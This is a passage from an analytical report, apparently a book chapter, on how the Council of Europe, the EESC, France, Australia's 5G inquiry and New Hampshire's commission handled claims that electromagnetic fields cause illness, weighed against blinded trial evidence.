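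Other parts of the report were stronger. Huss cited an analysis from Bern University in which 33% of industry-funded studies of phone radiation found some biological effect, against more than 80% of publicly funded ones. That gap is a good reason to ask who funded a study, though it doesn't settle which studies were right. He also reported that some results from Interphone, a large international study of phone users, linked long and heavy use to a higher risk of brain tumours. The World Health Organization's cancer agency relied largely on evidence of that kind for its "possibly carcinogenic" classification, issued four days after the Assembly adopted its resolution. Huss's worry about heavy phone use was therefore credible. Electromagnetic sensitivity had no comparable support, but he presented both with much the same confidence.

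The committee unanimously adopted his draft, which included a ban on mobile phones and Wi-Fi in schools, on 11 April. Silicon UK reported that the operators' trade association, GSMA, called the report an "unbalanced political assessment". The Assembly never voted on the text in full session. Its Standing Committee, which acts for it between sessions, adopted Resolution 1815 on 27 May, after members had replaced the school ban with a preference for wired internet and strict rules on pupils' phones.

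The rest of the resolution passed by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe was still far-reaching. Members asked governments to "pay particular attention to 'electrosensitive' people" and to create areas without wireless coverage for them. They also wanted governments to reconsider the scientific basis of the international exposure limits, label devices that emit microwaves, protect scientists who give early warnings and make lobby groups disclose their activities. For long-term indoor exposure, they proposed a ceiling of 0.6 volts per metre, falling later to 0.2. The limit that Huss gave for one common phone frequency was about 41 volts per metre. Because power rises with the square of field strength, the first ceiling allowed nearly 5,000 times less power than that limit, and the second about 42,000 times less. Huss did not explain the choice of 0.6, but it is probably the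 outdoor value proposed in the BioInitiative report of 2007. He relied heavily on that report, a review by 14 scientists, and acknowledged that he could not himself analyse the 2,000 or so studies it covered.

Scientific bodies had reached a different view. The World Health Organization had stated since 2005 that the condition had no clear diagnostic criteria and that no scientific basis existed for linking its symptoms to electromagnetic fields. It based that view mainly on the experiments that Huss left out.

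### How a provocation study works

A provocation study tests many sufferers' report that symptoms start within minutes of a device being switched on. In many of these trials, the experimenter first switches on a phone signal openly to check that the volunteer reacts to that signal in that room. A computer then randomly assigns each later session to be real or sham, and in a double-blind trial neither the volunteer nor the experimenter knows which it is. The volunteers' symptom ratings matter more than their guesses about whether the field is on, since a field could in principle cause a headache without anyone sensing it. If fields cause the symptoms, the ratings should be worse after real sessions than after sham ones.

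An American experiment from 1991 shows why blinding has to be strict. Sixteen of 100 patients repeatedly reacted to certain frequencies and never to the sham, while none of 25 healthy volunteers reacted to either. But the equipment and its operator were in the room with the patients, and the effect disappeared when the same group repeated the experiment with a screen in between.

Rubin, Das Munshi and Wessely (2005), in *Electromagnetic Hypersensitivity*, collected every blind or double-blind experiment they could find, published or not. They screened about 8,600 titles and abstracts and included 31 experiments on 725 people who considered themselves sensitive. Thirteen used computer screens, seven used mobile phone signals, and most of the others used weaker or more general sources. Twenty-four of the 31 found no evidence of a physical sensitivity.

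The other seven had found an effect, so the reviewers examined each one. In two cases, the same research groups had tried and failed to repeat the result. Three looked like statistical accidents. The last two contradicted each other, since volunteers' mood improved under the field in one and worsened in the other.

A striking result can arise by luck. In one case, a volunteer correctly judged nine times out of nine whether a phone hidden in a bag was on. Someone guessing would do that once in 512 attempts, but the phone experiments tested 125 people this way, so the chance that at least one of them would get all nine right by guessing was about 22%. Across all the experiments with usable figures, 9 of 319 sensitive volunteers (2.8%) seemed able to tell real exposure from sham, compared with 2 of 79 healthy volunteers (2.5%).

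Volunteers who knew the source was on did feel worse or said they could detect it, and in one study their beliefs about the field predicted their symptoms whether or not the beliefs were correct. Researchers call this a nocebo effect, in which the expectation of harm produces symptoms. Rubin and colleagues also admitted that most of the experiments had few volunteers and that symptoms lasting for days can carry over from one session into the next. Their funding came from a British research programme that the government and the mobile industry paid for jointly, which mattered to readers who shared Huss's suspicions.

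Five years later, Rubin, Nieto-Hernandez and Wessely (2010), in *Idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields (formerly 'electromagnetic hypersensitivity')*, added 15 new experiments, bringing the total to 46 experiments with 1,175 volunteers. They again found no robust evidence that fields trigger the symptoms, and found more support for the nocebo effect. They warned that doctors and policymakers who concentrate on the fields are unlikely to help patients in the long run. The review was in print more than a year before the Assembly asked for areas without coverage.

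### The opinion of 2015

Resolution 1815 was not binding, but campaigners could now cite it. About 50 people attended the EESC's public hearing on electromagnetic sensitivity in November 2014, according to the campaigning blog EMF Refugee (2014). Bernardo Hernández Bataller, who had suggested the subject, drafted the committee's opinion. The draft, EESC's *Electromagnetic hypersensitivity* (2015), called for binding laws to reduce exposure, recognition of the condition as an illness and a functional disability, and "white zones" free of fields that would include housing, hospitals and libraries.

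Hernández Bataller wrote that the Council of Europe and the World Health Organization had established the condition's existence, although the WHO had stated that it was not a medical diagnosis. He also credited the European Parliament with a resolution of 27 May 2011. That is the date of the Council of Europe's Resolution 1815, so he had probably counted one advisory text twice. A few witnesses had brought the claim to one assembly, and he was now presenting it to another as the settled view of several institutions.

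The draft argued mainly that sufferers have no symptoms away from fields, so any complaint that fades with distance from the source must be electromagnetic hypersensitivity. This is circular, since the nocebo effect would produce the same pattern in anyone who knows where the mast is. Hernández Bataller added that the opinion dealt with the consequences for sufferers, not the causes. That would have been a sensible limit, but he did not keep to it, because a law to reduce everybody's exposure, unlike a disability payment, makes sense only if exposure does harm.

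The EESC section responsible for the draft adopted it on 7 January 2015, after several close votes. An amendment to delete the description of the syndrome failed by 39 votes to 40. Another, to delete the call to recognise it as a disability, failed by 42 to 45. On 21 January the full EESC rejected the draft and adopted a counter-opinion, a replacement text taking a generally opposite view, by 138 votes to 110, with 19 abstentions.

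The adopted text, the EESC's *Opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee on 'Electromagnetic hypersensitivity'* (2015), accepted that sufferers "experience real symptoms" and called for efforts to reduce the disability. But it found no conclusive evidence that electromagnetic fields were responsible, relying on blind trials and a preliminary opinion from SCENIHR, the European Commission's scientific committee on new health risks. It also asked for more research on long-term exposure, such as more than 20 years of mobile phone use. Six days later SCENIHR (2015) published its final opinion, which confirmed that research consistently shows no causal link. The EESC's counter-opinion was right on the science but offered sufferers little practical help. It did not address how someone who avoids Wi-Fi should get hospital treatment or keep an office job, which the draft had at least raised.

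### The complaint about the author

Campaigners soon focused on who had written the counter-opinion. *Extracto de la valoración del proceso de elaboración de un dictamen* (2015), a Spanish-language statement by sufferers' associations, identified him as Richard Adams. He sat on the EESC as a consultant on ethical, social and environmental issues, in its consumer and environment category. The complainants said that he also worked for two organisations with links to telecommunications companies and had not declared them. They asked the EESC to annul the vote. It refused, and twelve complaints eventually reached the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, whose office investigates maladministration in EU bodies.

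The European Ombudsman (2016) found that the author's declaration of interests had listed no organisations, and that he had updated it only after the vote. O'Reilly did not put all the blame on him. When civil society groups accused him publicly, he immediately asked the EESC for guidance, but its legal service told him it could not deal with "private matters". The EESC argued that each member was responsible for his or her own declaration. O'Reilly concluded that this position fell short of the EESC's duty to work openly. She reasoned that members may represent an industry as long as their colleagues know which one.

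O'Reilly saw no reason for a new vote, because another member had raised the author's interests during the debate, so the voters knew about them. She noted, however, that the EESC's own rules had not ensured this. She was also unconvinced that members had received the counter-opinion "in good time", since they got it the day before the session. The EESC's rules would have allowed its leadership to send both texts back to the section for further study. She recommended full declarations of all relevant interests, updated yearly, and the EESC accepted. She closed the cases in June 2017.

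Campaigners claimed more than O'Reilly had found. The Galician association APDR (2016) announced that she had recognised the lobbies' part in the vote, and two Spanish members of the European Parliament, Torres Martínez and Iglesias (2015), had already told the Commission that lobbies had "boycotted" the draft. O'Reilly did not find that a company had influenced anyone, and she did not assess the science. The undeclared interests are a good reason to check the counter-opinion's claims against independent sources. One such source, SCENIHR's final opinion, supports them. But the EESC had given its critics a legitimate complaint about procedure, and many of them treated it as proof of their medical claim.

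### Later reviews and the critics' replies

The World Health Organization has since commissioned reviews of both kinds of evidence. *The effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields exposure on human self-reported symptoms* (Bosch-Capblanch, Esu et al., 2024) covers experiments on short exposures, and Germany's radiation protection office has assessed it in detail (BfS, 2024). The reviewers found 40 eligible studies among 8,908 publications and made ten comparisons of real and sham exposure, covering headache, sleep and overall symptoms. All ten differences were less than a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual spread of scores between people), and none was statistically significant. Sensitive volunteers detected the field no better than chance.

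The evidence was thinner for people who reported electromagnetic sensitivity. No comparison involving these volunteers drew on more than three experiments, and none examined sleep, although poor sleep is one of their most common complaints. The reviewers later published a correction of several errors, and BfS took the corrected figures into account.

*The effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields exposure on tinnitus* (Röösli, Dongus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on long-term exposure in everyday life. It included 13 papers from eight studies that followed people over time and one that compared patients with healthy people, with 486,558 participants in total, all in Europe. The papers gave no indication that fields below exposure limits cause symptoms, but the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Heavy phone users differ from other people in sleep,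 exercise and much else, and researchers find it hard to separate the effects of those habits from those of the radiation.

Critics rejected both reviews. According to Microwave News (2025), some called for the retraction of the long-term review in July 2024, and a group of scientists and activists later urged the World Health Organization to scrap its work on radiofrequency fields and start again. Michael Bevington of the charity Electrosensitivity UK wrote to the journal about the experimental review, and the review team replied that September. *Electrohypersensitivity* (de Vocht and Röösli, 2025) answered the main objections together. Röösli had worked on both reviews, so he was partly defending his own results.

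Critics first object that the trials are too short. De Vocht and Röösli accept that provocation studies capture only quick effects, but reply that many sufferers report quick effects. For slow effects, they can only point to the long-term studies, which provide evidence of very low certainty. This is the critics' strongest objection, but it also weakens the case based on sufferers' own accounts, because a person harmed over years could not know from experience that a particular mast was to blame.

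Another objection is that the trials recruited the wrong volunteers. Researchers have no validated test for the condition, as Baliatsas, Van Kamp and colleagues (2012) found, so they accept anyone who claims to be sensitive. BfS agreed that a few people who really react could be hidden among many who do not. But volunteers got symptoms when they knew the field was on, and the same people showed no effect of the field once the trial was blind. Some reported symptoms when experimenters falsely told them a field was present.

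Most trials used only one or two signals, but sufferers say they each react to a different one. Researchers including van Moorselaar et al. (2017) therefore tailored the exposure to each volunteer, and some teams tested people in their own homes. De Vocht and Röösli report that these trials did not find a sensitive person either.

Belpomme, whose patients Huss had cited, and his colleagues have also argued that the tests rely on subjective reports and do not remove every background field. Their paper, *The Critical Importance of Molecular Biomarkers and Imaging* (2021), proposes objective biological markers instead. Rubin and colleagues had addressed background fields in 2005, noting that several experiments had shielded the room or controlled for other sources, and that sufferers say they notice devices in everyday life, where background fields are present. Markers would be useful, but to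 find one, researchers need a group of people who are known to be sensitive, and so far they can identify such people only by asking them. Sufferers tend to have a faster pulse, which could come from the field or from the distress of feeling surrounded by it.

### France separates the illness from its cause

France passed a law on exposure to electromagnetic waves on 9 February 2015, less than three weeks after the EESC vote. The law, proposed by the Green deputy Laurence Abeille, banned Wi-Fi in nursery rooms for children under three and required primary schools to switch it off when lessons did not need it. It also required the government to report to Parliament on electromagnetic hypersensitivity within a year. Deputies therefore did not have to decide whether the condition was real, a question that members of the Assembly and the EESC had tried to settle by vote.

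The fullest answer came from ANSES, the national agency for food, environmental and occupational health, in March 2018, well after the one-year deadline. Its experts had heard from sufferers' associations, doctors and scientists, and had published a draft for public comment in 2016. They found no solid experimental evidence that electromagnetic fields cause the symptoms. They also concluded that sufferers' pain and distress are real, and that the health system should respond whatever the cause. They recommended training for doctors and social workers, better coordination of care, and continued research.

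The 2015 counter-opinion had also separated the symptoms from the question of their cause, and campaigners took it as a defeat. ANSES followed a better procedure, because sufferers could comment before the conclusions were final, and it recommended practical steps. It did not settle the argument, and many associations still blame the fields.

Whether separating symptoms from their cause satisfies petitioners depends on what they ask for. Recognition, medical care and help at work do not require agreement about the cause. Sweden treats sufferers as people with reduced capacity, and de Vocht and Röösli believe that authorities who pay disability compensation are judging how impaired a person is, without ruling on the cause. An employer can likewise provide a wired connection and a desk away from the router, at little cost, without settling the cause. The number of people who need this kind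 of help may be small. In surveys, between 1.5% and 13% of people described themselves as sensitive, but in German-speaking Switzerland only about 70 a year used an advice service that researchers had advertised widely.

White zones are harder to judge. Sufferers may well feel better in a place they believe to be free of fields, even if the belief itself causes the improvement. But a public authority that builds one also signals that the fields are dangerous, which could deepen the fear that produces the symptoms. The case for lower limits for everybody depends entirely on whether fields cause the symptoms, and here ANSES turns the petitioners down. A legislature should state that refusal openly, because a sympathetic reply about suffering can otherwise look like a way of avoiding the question.

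It should also explain what evidence would change its position. One volunteer who could repeatedly tell a real field from a sham in a properly blinded trial would be enough to reopen the question. De Vocht and Röösli suggest that patients' groups could run such trials if they keep to scientific standards. This would also address the objection that sufferers do not trust the researchers.

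## The Australian parliament's inquiry into 5G, 2019–2020

On 13 September 2019 Australia's communications minister, Paul Fletcher, asked the House of Representatives Standing Committee on Communications and the Arts to inquire into 5G. The terms of reference covered the network's capability, capacity and deployment, and its uses for business and government. They excluded national security and did not mention health, but worries about radiofrequency fields reached the committee anyway. According to Sadler's *Govt rejects most of 5G inquiry recommendations*, the committee had five members from the governing coalition and three from Labor.

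### A filter that worked after admission

The House of Representatives Standing Committee on Communications and the Arts received 537 submissions, according to its report, *The Next Gen Future* (2020). Private citizens sent most of them, and a large number dealt only with health. Because the invitation asked for submissions "addressing the terms of reference", staff could have rejected letters about cancer as irrelevant. The committee accepted them, including many that arrived after the closing date, and acknowledged that people had had few earlier chances to raise these concerns.

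Accepting the submissions put the writers' views on the public record, but the members did not investigate the claims in any depth. The committee said that it "is not a health committee" and was therefore limited in what it could do. Its terms of reference allowed health submissions but also gave members a reason not to assess them. The committee concluded that 5G was safe without asking the minister for wider terms or recommending that a health committee or an independent panel take up the question, though it could have done either.

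The radiation agency, ARPANSA, also noticed that the terms of reference concerned the technology and its uses, but it sent a submission on safety because the public kept asking it the same questions. The narrow scope therefore did not keep health out of the inquiry. It would have been more honest to exclude health openly, as the terms did with national security, or to include it and find the expertise to assess it.

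The Australian Mobile Telecommunications Association (AMTA), the industry's trade body, told the committee that 25% of respondents to a recent Roy Morgan survey were concerned about the health and safety implications of 5G. That is a substantial minority, but a much smaller share than the submissions might suggest.

### Who assured the committee that 5G was safe

The chair, David Gillespie, wrote in his foreword that the committee "has been assured that 5G is safe." The assurance came mainly from ARPANSA, which sets Australia's exposure limits and so was partly vouching for its own work. Its witness, Ken Karipidis, testified that heating is the only established health effect of radio waves and that phone networks operate far below the level that causes it. Rodney Croft's research centre on the biological effects of electromagnetic fields added that the skin would absorb most of the energy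 from the higher frequencies planned for 5G. Employees of Telstra, the country's largest phone company, and of the equipment maker Nokia told the committee that the new antennas would not need more power.

These were sensible people to ask, and their conclusions matched those of the World Health Organization and ICNIRP. The committee handled the opposing evidence less carefully. Submitters often cited the 5G Appeal, in which scientists and doctors called for a halt to the rollout, and the BioInitiative report, which Huss had relied on. The committee described the main claims in each and printed ARPANSA's rebuttals.

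Submitters also cited a large US National Toxicology Program experiment that exposed rats and mice to phone signals for two years. The committee explained that the signals were 2G and 3G, and that the animals received radiation over their whole bodies at doses at or above the legal limit for any part of a phone user's body. Those are good reasons not to apply the result to a 5G mast, but the committee mentioned the result only in its footnotes, in the title of a news release linking high exposure to cancer in male rats.

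Another footnote shows that Karipidis was the lead author of a study that ARPANSA had recommended to the committee as evidence. The study found no increase in brain tumours in Australia attributable to mobile phones. It may well be right, but members should have told readers that the witness was describing his own research.

The committee's account of the safety evidence also omits the 2011 "possibly carcinogenic" classification, on which many submitters relied. ARPANSA had addressed it in its submission, noting that pickled vegetables and aloe vera are in the same category. The classification was probably the submitters' best-supported point, and the committee could have answered it in a sentence or two by explaining what "limited evidence" means.

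In February 2020 the committee heard from critics in Perth and Melbourne, including campaign groups, a scientific association that objected to the exposure limits, and Don Maisch, who had written a doctoral thesis on how telecommunications standards are set. In discussing health, the report quotes submissions but cites none of these witnesses' oral evidence.

Some submitters described their own illnesses. Elizabeth Pender wrote that radiation from a nearby tower ruined her sleep and threatened her return to part-time work. ARPANSA accepted that such symptoms are real and cited the blind trials on their cause. ANSES had considered much the same evidence and recommended better care for sufferers, but none of the Australian committee's 14 recommendations concerned their treatment.

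### Consultation and a public information campaign

The most useful result of the inquiry for the health submitters was recommendation 10, in which the committee asked ARPANSA to set up a way of consulting the public about safe levels of radiation. A forum for this purpose, the Electromagnetic Energy Reference Group, had existed since 1997. ARPANSA decided in 2019 that the group was no longer effective and told its members on 25 November, six days after the inquiry's first hearing, that it was closing. The committee thought the group should have continued and urged the agency to revive it immediately or replace it.

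Recommendation 11 asked the government to work with the communications regulator on an information campaign that would respond to public concerns. Ministers had already announced a campaign on 16 December 2019. The Australian Government's *Building community confidence in 5G safety* (2019) promised A$9 million over four years for research and public education, to build confidence in mobile networks and "address misinformation". Four of the six hearings were still to come, including the two at which critics spoke. Ministers do not have to wait for a committee before they act, but they had taken a public position on the critics' claims two months before members heard from the critics.

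The government replied to the report on 12 November 2020. It supported six recommendations, two more in principle, and only "noted" the other six (Parliament of Australia, *Government Response*, 2020). It supported the campaign, for which it had set aside A$1.8 million, but only noted the recommendation on consultation (Australian Government, 2020). It moved the main responsibility for informing the public about radiation from ARPANSA to the communications department, leaving the agency to concentrate on research and on consulting radiation experts. Members of the public could still put questions to ARPANSA's scientists and comment on a draft of its new exposure standard, but the government did not restore a standing forum where they could challenge the agency's decisions.

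### Who decides what counts as misinformation

Gillespie's foreword refers to "a vast amount of misinformation", and the committee wrote that it had preyed on people's fears through social media. The committee mostly treated the submitters as misled, not dishonest. But it did not list the claims it considered false, so the label cast doubt on all the health submissions. One submitter warned that 5G would cook bees from the inside, for which there is no good evidence. Others complained, correctly, that Australia's exposure standard dated from 2002, and ARPANSA was already planning to revise it.

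In its submission, Telstra had asked the government to counter misinformation with a public campaign explaining that 5G was safe. Sadler, in *5G needs public campaign*, quotes the company as saying that false claims about 5G were circulating on a scale not seen with earlier networks, and that there was evidence "foreign actors" influenced some of the messages. Computerworld reports that Telstra also proposed training for doctors, and wanted the government to lead because some people, "not surprisingly", did not trust the industry's messages.

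Many submitters distrusted this alliance. Officials' internal papers from the inquiry list the claim that telecommunications companies' research is biased among the main themes of the submissions. The communications department, by then called DITRDCA, later released these papers as *FOI 23-140*. Other submitters said that the industry had corrupted ARPANSA or funded ICNIRP. If so, the companies building the network would be helping to decide which doubts about it the government treated as false.

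One of Telstra's examples partly supports the objection. The company complained of claims that 5G "hasn't been tested", and replied that it had measured its network and found it complied with the limits. But critics usually meant that nobody had studied the long-term effects on people. Telstra's tests could not answer them, because checking that a network complies with the limits does not show whether the limits are right.

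Emails between officials also show the industry's involvement in the government's message. AMTA had asked the health department for a statement on 5G safety by the chief medical officer, Brendan Murphy. In November 2019 Murphy suggested that staff get back to the association and "outline a strategy", according to the Australian Department of Health's *FOI request 2391 Chief Medical Officer statement on safety of 5G technology* (2021). By 6 December officials had written a statement "as per AMTA's request" and planned to release it after the ministers' announcement. They also sent AMTA a draft. An official in the communications department who was preparing for a hearing proposed asking whether the department could supply questions for government MPs to ask it. The released papers do not show whether any MP received them.

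None of this shows that the industry changed the scientific advice. The Australian Department of Health's *FOI 2331 release of documents safety of 5G technology* (2022) shows that the department asked ARPANSA to check the statement, and that the agency corrected a detail about how the communications regulator uses its standard. Telstra's proposal also had support outside the industry. According to The New Daily's *5G safety fears debunked* (2019), the consumer body for phone and internet users welcomed the government's programme and told the committee that such information was better coming from an independent government source. The industry probably influenced when the government spoke and how prominently. But officials undermined the value of an independent source by drafting its statement at a trade association's request.

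### Where the wording came from

Michael Jensen, a researcher at the University of Canberra, tried to trace the submitters' claims. His results appeared in The Conversation in July 2020 and in Nieman Lab's *A debate over 5G shows how misinformation has made its way* (2020). Jensen began with two websites known for conspiracy theories, the Center for Research on Globalization and Zero Hedge, which other researchers had linked to pro-Russian messaging. He collected false claims about 5G and health from their most popular Facebook posts, traced them across Facebook, and found ten public groups that had carried them. One, Australians for Safe Technology, had 48,000 members.

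He then compared posts in these groups with the 530 submissions that Parliament had put online, using the kind of software that detects plagiarism in student essays. The software scores each pair of texts from 0 (entirely different) to 1 (identical). Thirty-eight submissions scored at least 0.5 against posts in a group about the dangers of 5G and microwaves, and 35 scored at least 0.5 against posts in Australians for Safe Technology. Jensen added these together and concluded that half of the language in 73 submissions matched the groups' posts word for word.

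That would be about 14% of the submissions, but the figure may be too high. The groups shared some of the same stories, so one submission could match both, and Jensen did not say whether he removed such overlaps. If all 35 were among the 38, the share would be about 7%. Either way, more than five in six submissions fell below his threshold. A similarity score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that half the words are identical, since many such programs also score shared vocabulary.

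Jensen's method also cannot show who copied whom. A submitter may have copied a Facebook post, a group may have posted a model submission, or both may have used the same leaflet. Nor does the method provide evidence that a foreign government influenced the inquiry, since he scored the submissions against Facebook groups and not against the two websites. He also treated complaints that nobody had consented to 5G as a sign of conspiracy thinking. Some submitters did make far-fetched claims about consent, such as that the rollout broke the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments. But a resident who objects that a company can put an antenna outside the house without permission is making an ordinary political complaint.

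Officials also noticed copying. In a log of the first 450 submissions, sorted by theme, they noted beside one that its wording had appeared in numerous letters to MPs. Several entries describe the rollout as "undemocratic, premature, unnecessary", and three contain almost the same passage about a 2018 rule that let companies install small antennas without giving communities or councils a say. Campaign letters therefore spread a well-founded complaint about planning law as well as fears about health.

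### Siting, privacy and research

Under the Telecommunications Act 1997, phone companies may install equipment classed as "low-impact" without following some state planning laws. This power matters more with 5G, because the fastest service needs small antennas every 200 to 300 metres, often on lamp posts. Queensland's transport department told the committee that companies did not need its consent to use its poles, and that it had only five business days to object. It said it could not check notices in time if they increased twentyfold in two years. The City of Melbourne said the drafters of the rules had not foreseen so many antennas.

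In recommendation 4, the committee asked the communications department to assess the companies' powers, "especially in relation to the timeframes for raising objections". The evidence it cited came from public bodies, though residents had made similar complaints. Its account of community concerns covers health, the environment and privacy, but not residents' wish for a say over antennas. Officials had planned to use their own hearing to correct the record on points raised by Queensland's transport department and a water utility, so they were not only worried about campaigners' claims.

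The government also only noted this recommendation. It promised fact sheets explaining to landowners and councils how to object within the existing time limits. It agreed to review the low-impact rules, but partly so that companies could build faster.

The officials' log lists the City of Melbourne as wanting a moratorium and claiming that nobody had tested the long-term effects of 5G radiation. But the committee quotes the same submission as welcoming the technology's "outstanding opportunities", and the city was trialling 5G. Officials had probably entered another submitter's views under the city's name. Anyone relying on the log would have missed the council's practical complaint about antenna density and thought it opposed 5G on health grounds.

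The committee cited about 40 submissions that raised concerns about personal privacy, and others about surveillance, data gathering and the hacking of household devices, but did not respond to them. Its recommendation on data security covered suppliers of network equipment, not what companies may do with information from people's homes. These concerns did not depend on medical expertise or any particular view about radiation, so the committee's reason for not investigating health did not apply to them.

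The state of research on higher frequencies was more closely tied to the health claims, but people could ask for more studies without believing that 5G caused cancer. Dariusz Leszczynski, a biochemist who had taken part in the 2011 classification, argued on Triple J radio in May 2019 that too little was known about how the shorter waves affect skin. Croft replied on the same programme that the waves would warm skin only very slightly, and Karipidis said that scientists had already studied them because radar and satellites use them. One submitter sent the committee a paper by Leszczynski on gaps in the research, which the committee listed as an exhibit but did not discuss.

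None of the committee's recommendations called for health research. The government said scientists had "extensively researched" the higher frequencies and found them safe, but it also gave ARPANSA A$2 million to upgrade a laboratory for work on those frequencies. Submitters who had asked for more studies got some of what they wanted, although many had asked for research independent of ARPANSA.

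## 5G and Wi-Fi in New Hampshire and Oregon: two ways to commission a study

The Australian committee declined to assess claims about radiation and health and did not recommend that anyone else do so. In 2019 the legislatures of New Hampshire and Oregon passed laws requiring such an assessment. New Hampshire set up a commission of politicians, officials, scientists and interested parties and let it choose its own evidence. Oregon told its health authority to review published studies, and the authority's staff did so under written search rules. By the end of 2020 a majority of the New Hampshire commission had endorsed 15 measures, most of them meant to reduce or track exposure to wireless radiation, while the Oregon reviewers had found too little evidence of harm to recommend anything to schools.

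### How a campaign became a commission

Cecelia Doucette, who runs the campaign group Massachusetts for Safe Technology, described the origin of the New Hampshire law in an email. Vick (2020), a Californian, forwarded the email to her county's health commission as *NH Legislature Releases Groundbreaking Report on EMF, 5G Harm*. By Doucette's account, a resident raised the subject with her state representative, Patrick Abrami, an engineer who had been taught that radio waves do harm only by heating. He looked into the research, changed his mind and drafted a bill. He and the resident then drove to Doucette's house, where she spent an afternoon showing him more studies, insurers' exclusions for radiation damage, legal fine print and what she saw as failures by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sets the national exposure limits.

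*House Bill 522* (2019), passed by New Hampshire's legislature, gave a new commission eight questions to consider. They included why insurers exclude wireless radiation, why phone makers tell users to keep the device at least 5 millimetres from the body, and why the FCC had "ignored" thousands of studies showing DNA damage, tumours and infertility. Most of the questions rested on assumptions that the commission was supposed to investigate. The commission also had to issue a policy statement that either declared 5G safe or set out the action needed to protect people, which left no obvious place for a finding that the evidence was inconclusive.

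At the House hearing in February 2019, Frank Clegg, a former president of Microsoft Canada, and Paul Héroux, a toxicologist at McGill University, came from Canada to testify for the bill. Industry lobbyists had briefed the committee on the benefits of 5G that morning. The House committee backed the bill 11 to 8, the Senate's health committee backed it 5 to 0, and the governor signed it on 19 July.

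The Act divided the power to fill 15 seats. The Speaker of the House chose three representatives and a member of the public with expertise in the biological effects of radiofrequency fields. The president of the Senate chose two senators and someone from the wireless industry. The governor chose a member of the public, and the remaining seats went to two state departments, the university system, the state medical society and two business bodies. The arrangement looked balanced, but the Speaker gave the expert's seat to Héroux, who had testified for the bill.

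The commission's final report, which Friedman (2023) attached to his *Testimony in Support of LD 697* in Maine, lists 13 members, with Abrami as chair. They included engineers, doctors, a lawyer from the attorney general's office and Bethanne Cooley of CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. The medical society's nominee, a specialist in environmental medicine, was a member in January 2020 but is not on the final list.

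### The ten speakers

The commission met 13 times between September 2019 and October 2020, pausing for several months when the pandemic closed the State House. It heard ten main speakers. Two were commission members, Héroux and the electrical engineer Kent Chamberlin, and two came from the Environmental Health Trust, which campaigns for lower exposure. Clegg presented a video, and a scientist from the National Toxicology Program described its experiment on rats and mice. Only one speaker, the physicist Eric Swanson of the University of Pittsburgh, argued that fields below the limits do no harm. The majority described him as representing the telecommunications industry.

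The minutes of Swanson's session in November 2019 show the weakness of the format, because two of the people weighing his evidence were also defending their own work. Swanson praised the engineering body whose committees advise on exposure limits but, when Héroux asked, said he had never attended one of its meetings. Héroux had, and recalled volunteering there for a panel on lung cancer among workers exposed to electromagnetic fields and never hearing back. Swanson then criticised Héroux's own theory that fields from phones disturb the movement of protons in water. He said experiments had needed at least 2 million volts per centimetre to affect a chemical reaction, while a phone produces at most about one volt per centimetre. He also disputed a calculation of Chamberlin's.

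Some of Swanson's arguments were poor. He pointed out that sunlight delivers 16 times the FCC limit, which is not reassuring, because sunlight causes skin cancer. Chamberlin's objection that the experiments behind the limit were short was better. The session ran out of time, and Abrami said Swanson might dial in to a later meeting, but Swanson is not among the later speakers.

Federal agencies did not accept the commission's invitations to testify. Denise Ricciardi, the governor's appointee, instead sent the National Cancer Institute a long list of questions. The institute answered them one by one in July 2020, mostly by explaining that the FCC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were responsible for safety. Its answers also revealed a gap in regulation, as it knew of no federal agency charged with checking whether wireless signals are safe for trees, birds or insects.

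### What the majority recommended

Seven members drafted the recommendations after the July 2020 meeting, and the full commission voted on them in September and October. The majority wanted:

- a resolution urging Congress and the federal government to make the FCC commission an independent review of its limits;
- health warnings on state websites, and labels on every structure in the public right-of-way that carries a 5G antenna;
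- wired or optical connections in place of Wi-Fi in schools and public libraries, within five years of getting the money;
- minimum distances between new antennas and homes, businesses and schools, unless the owners waive them;
- measurements at every wireless site by an independent contractor, with power for the town to shut down a site that exceeds the limits;
- phones that stop transmitting when held against the body;
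- safety limits to protect plants and wildlife.

The proposals to check that antennas comply with the existing limits and to ask who is responsible for wildlife make sense whether or not those limits are right. Warning labels and the removal of school Wi-Fi are worthwhile only if ordinary exposure does harm. The majority justified many of its proposals by the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act against a serious risk before anyone has proved it. Legislators are entitled to make that judgement, but the majority also wrote as though the harm was largely established.

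It explained the disagreement with federal agencies by calling them "captured", citing a report by the journalist Norm Alster that a Harvard ethics centre had published. An Environmental Health Trust speaker supported the charge by listing FCC commissioners' careers. Tom Wheeler, a former chair, had once led CTIA, and Ajit Pai, the chair at the time, had been a lawyer at Verizon. These connections are a good reason for people outside the FCC to check its limits, but they do not explain why health authorities in Britain, Sweden, Norway, Canada and Australia, all of which Swanson had cited, also saw no established harm.

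### The minority's case

Cooley, Senator James Gray and David Juvet of the state's Business and Industry Association signed a minority report, which the commission printed with the majority's. They began with the science, noting that the FCC's limits, like ICNIRP's, include a 50-fold safety margin and that phones must pass tests at their highest power. A 2020 FDA review of about 125 animal studies and 70 human studies had found no measurable harm at or below the limits. The American Cancer Society's chief medical officer had said that brain tumour rates had been flat for 40 years, although almost everyone now uses a phone.

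They argued, as the radiation agency's scientist had in Australia, that 5G's higher frequencies are not new. They cited 85 studies of these frequencies, published between 1976 and 2018, from a list on a CTIA website. Counting studies doesn't show what they found, and the majority's references to "thousands" have the same weakness.

Their legal argument was stronger. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars states and towns from restricting antennas because of the health effects of emissions that comply with the federal limits. In September 2020 a federal court had struck down a rule in Berkeley, California, that required shops to warn customers about phones. The three predicted that courts would strike down many of the recommendations too, at public expense.

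The minority also complained about the procedure. They said that several members had arrived with their minds made up and that the commission had heard only part of Swanson's evidence. They also said that it had turned down another expert in the summer of 2020 and then let an opponent of wireless technology address a subcommittee. The majority wrote in one place that the pandemic had kept it from hearing as many experts as planned, and in another that ten were enough. The minority added that members had ignored the instruction to study the advantages of 5G, and the 15 recommendations support this claim.

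Like the Australian committee, the minority left the 2011 "possibly carcinogenic" classification out of its account. It did accept that people should be able to learn how to reduce their exposure, and to measure the fields in a home before buying or renting it, as long as the state did not require or pay for the testing.

### The bill and the report's second life

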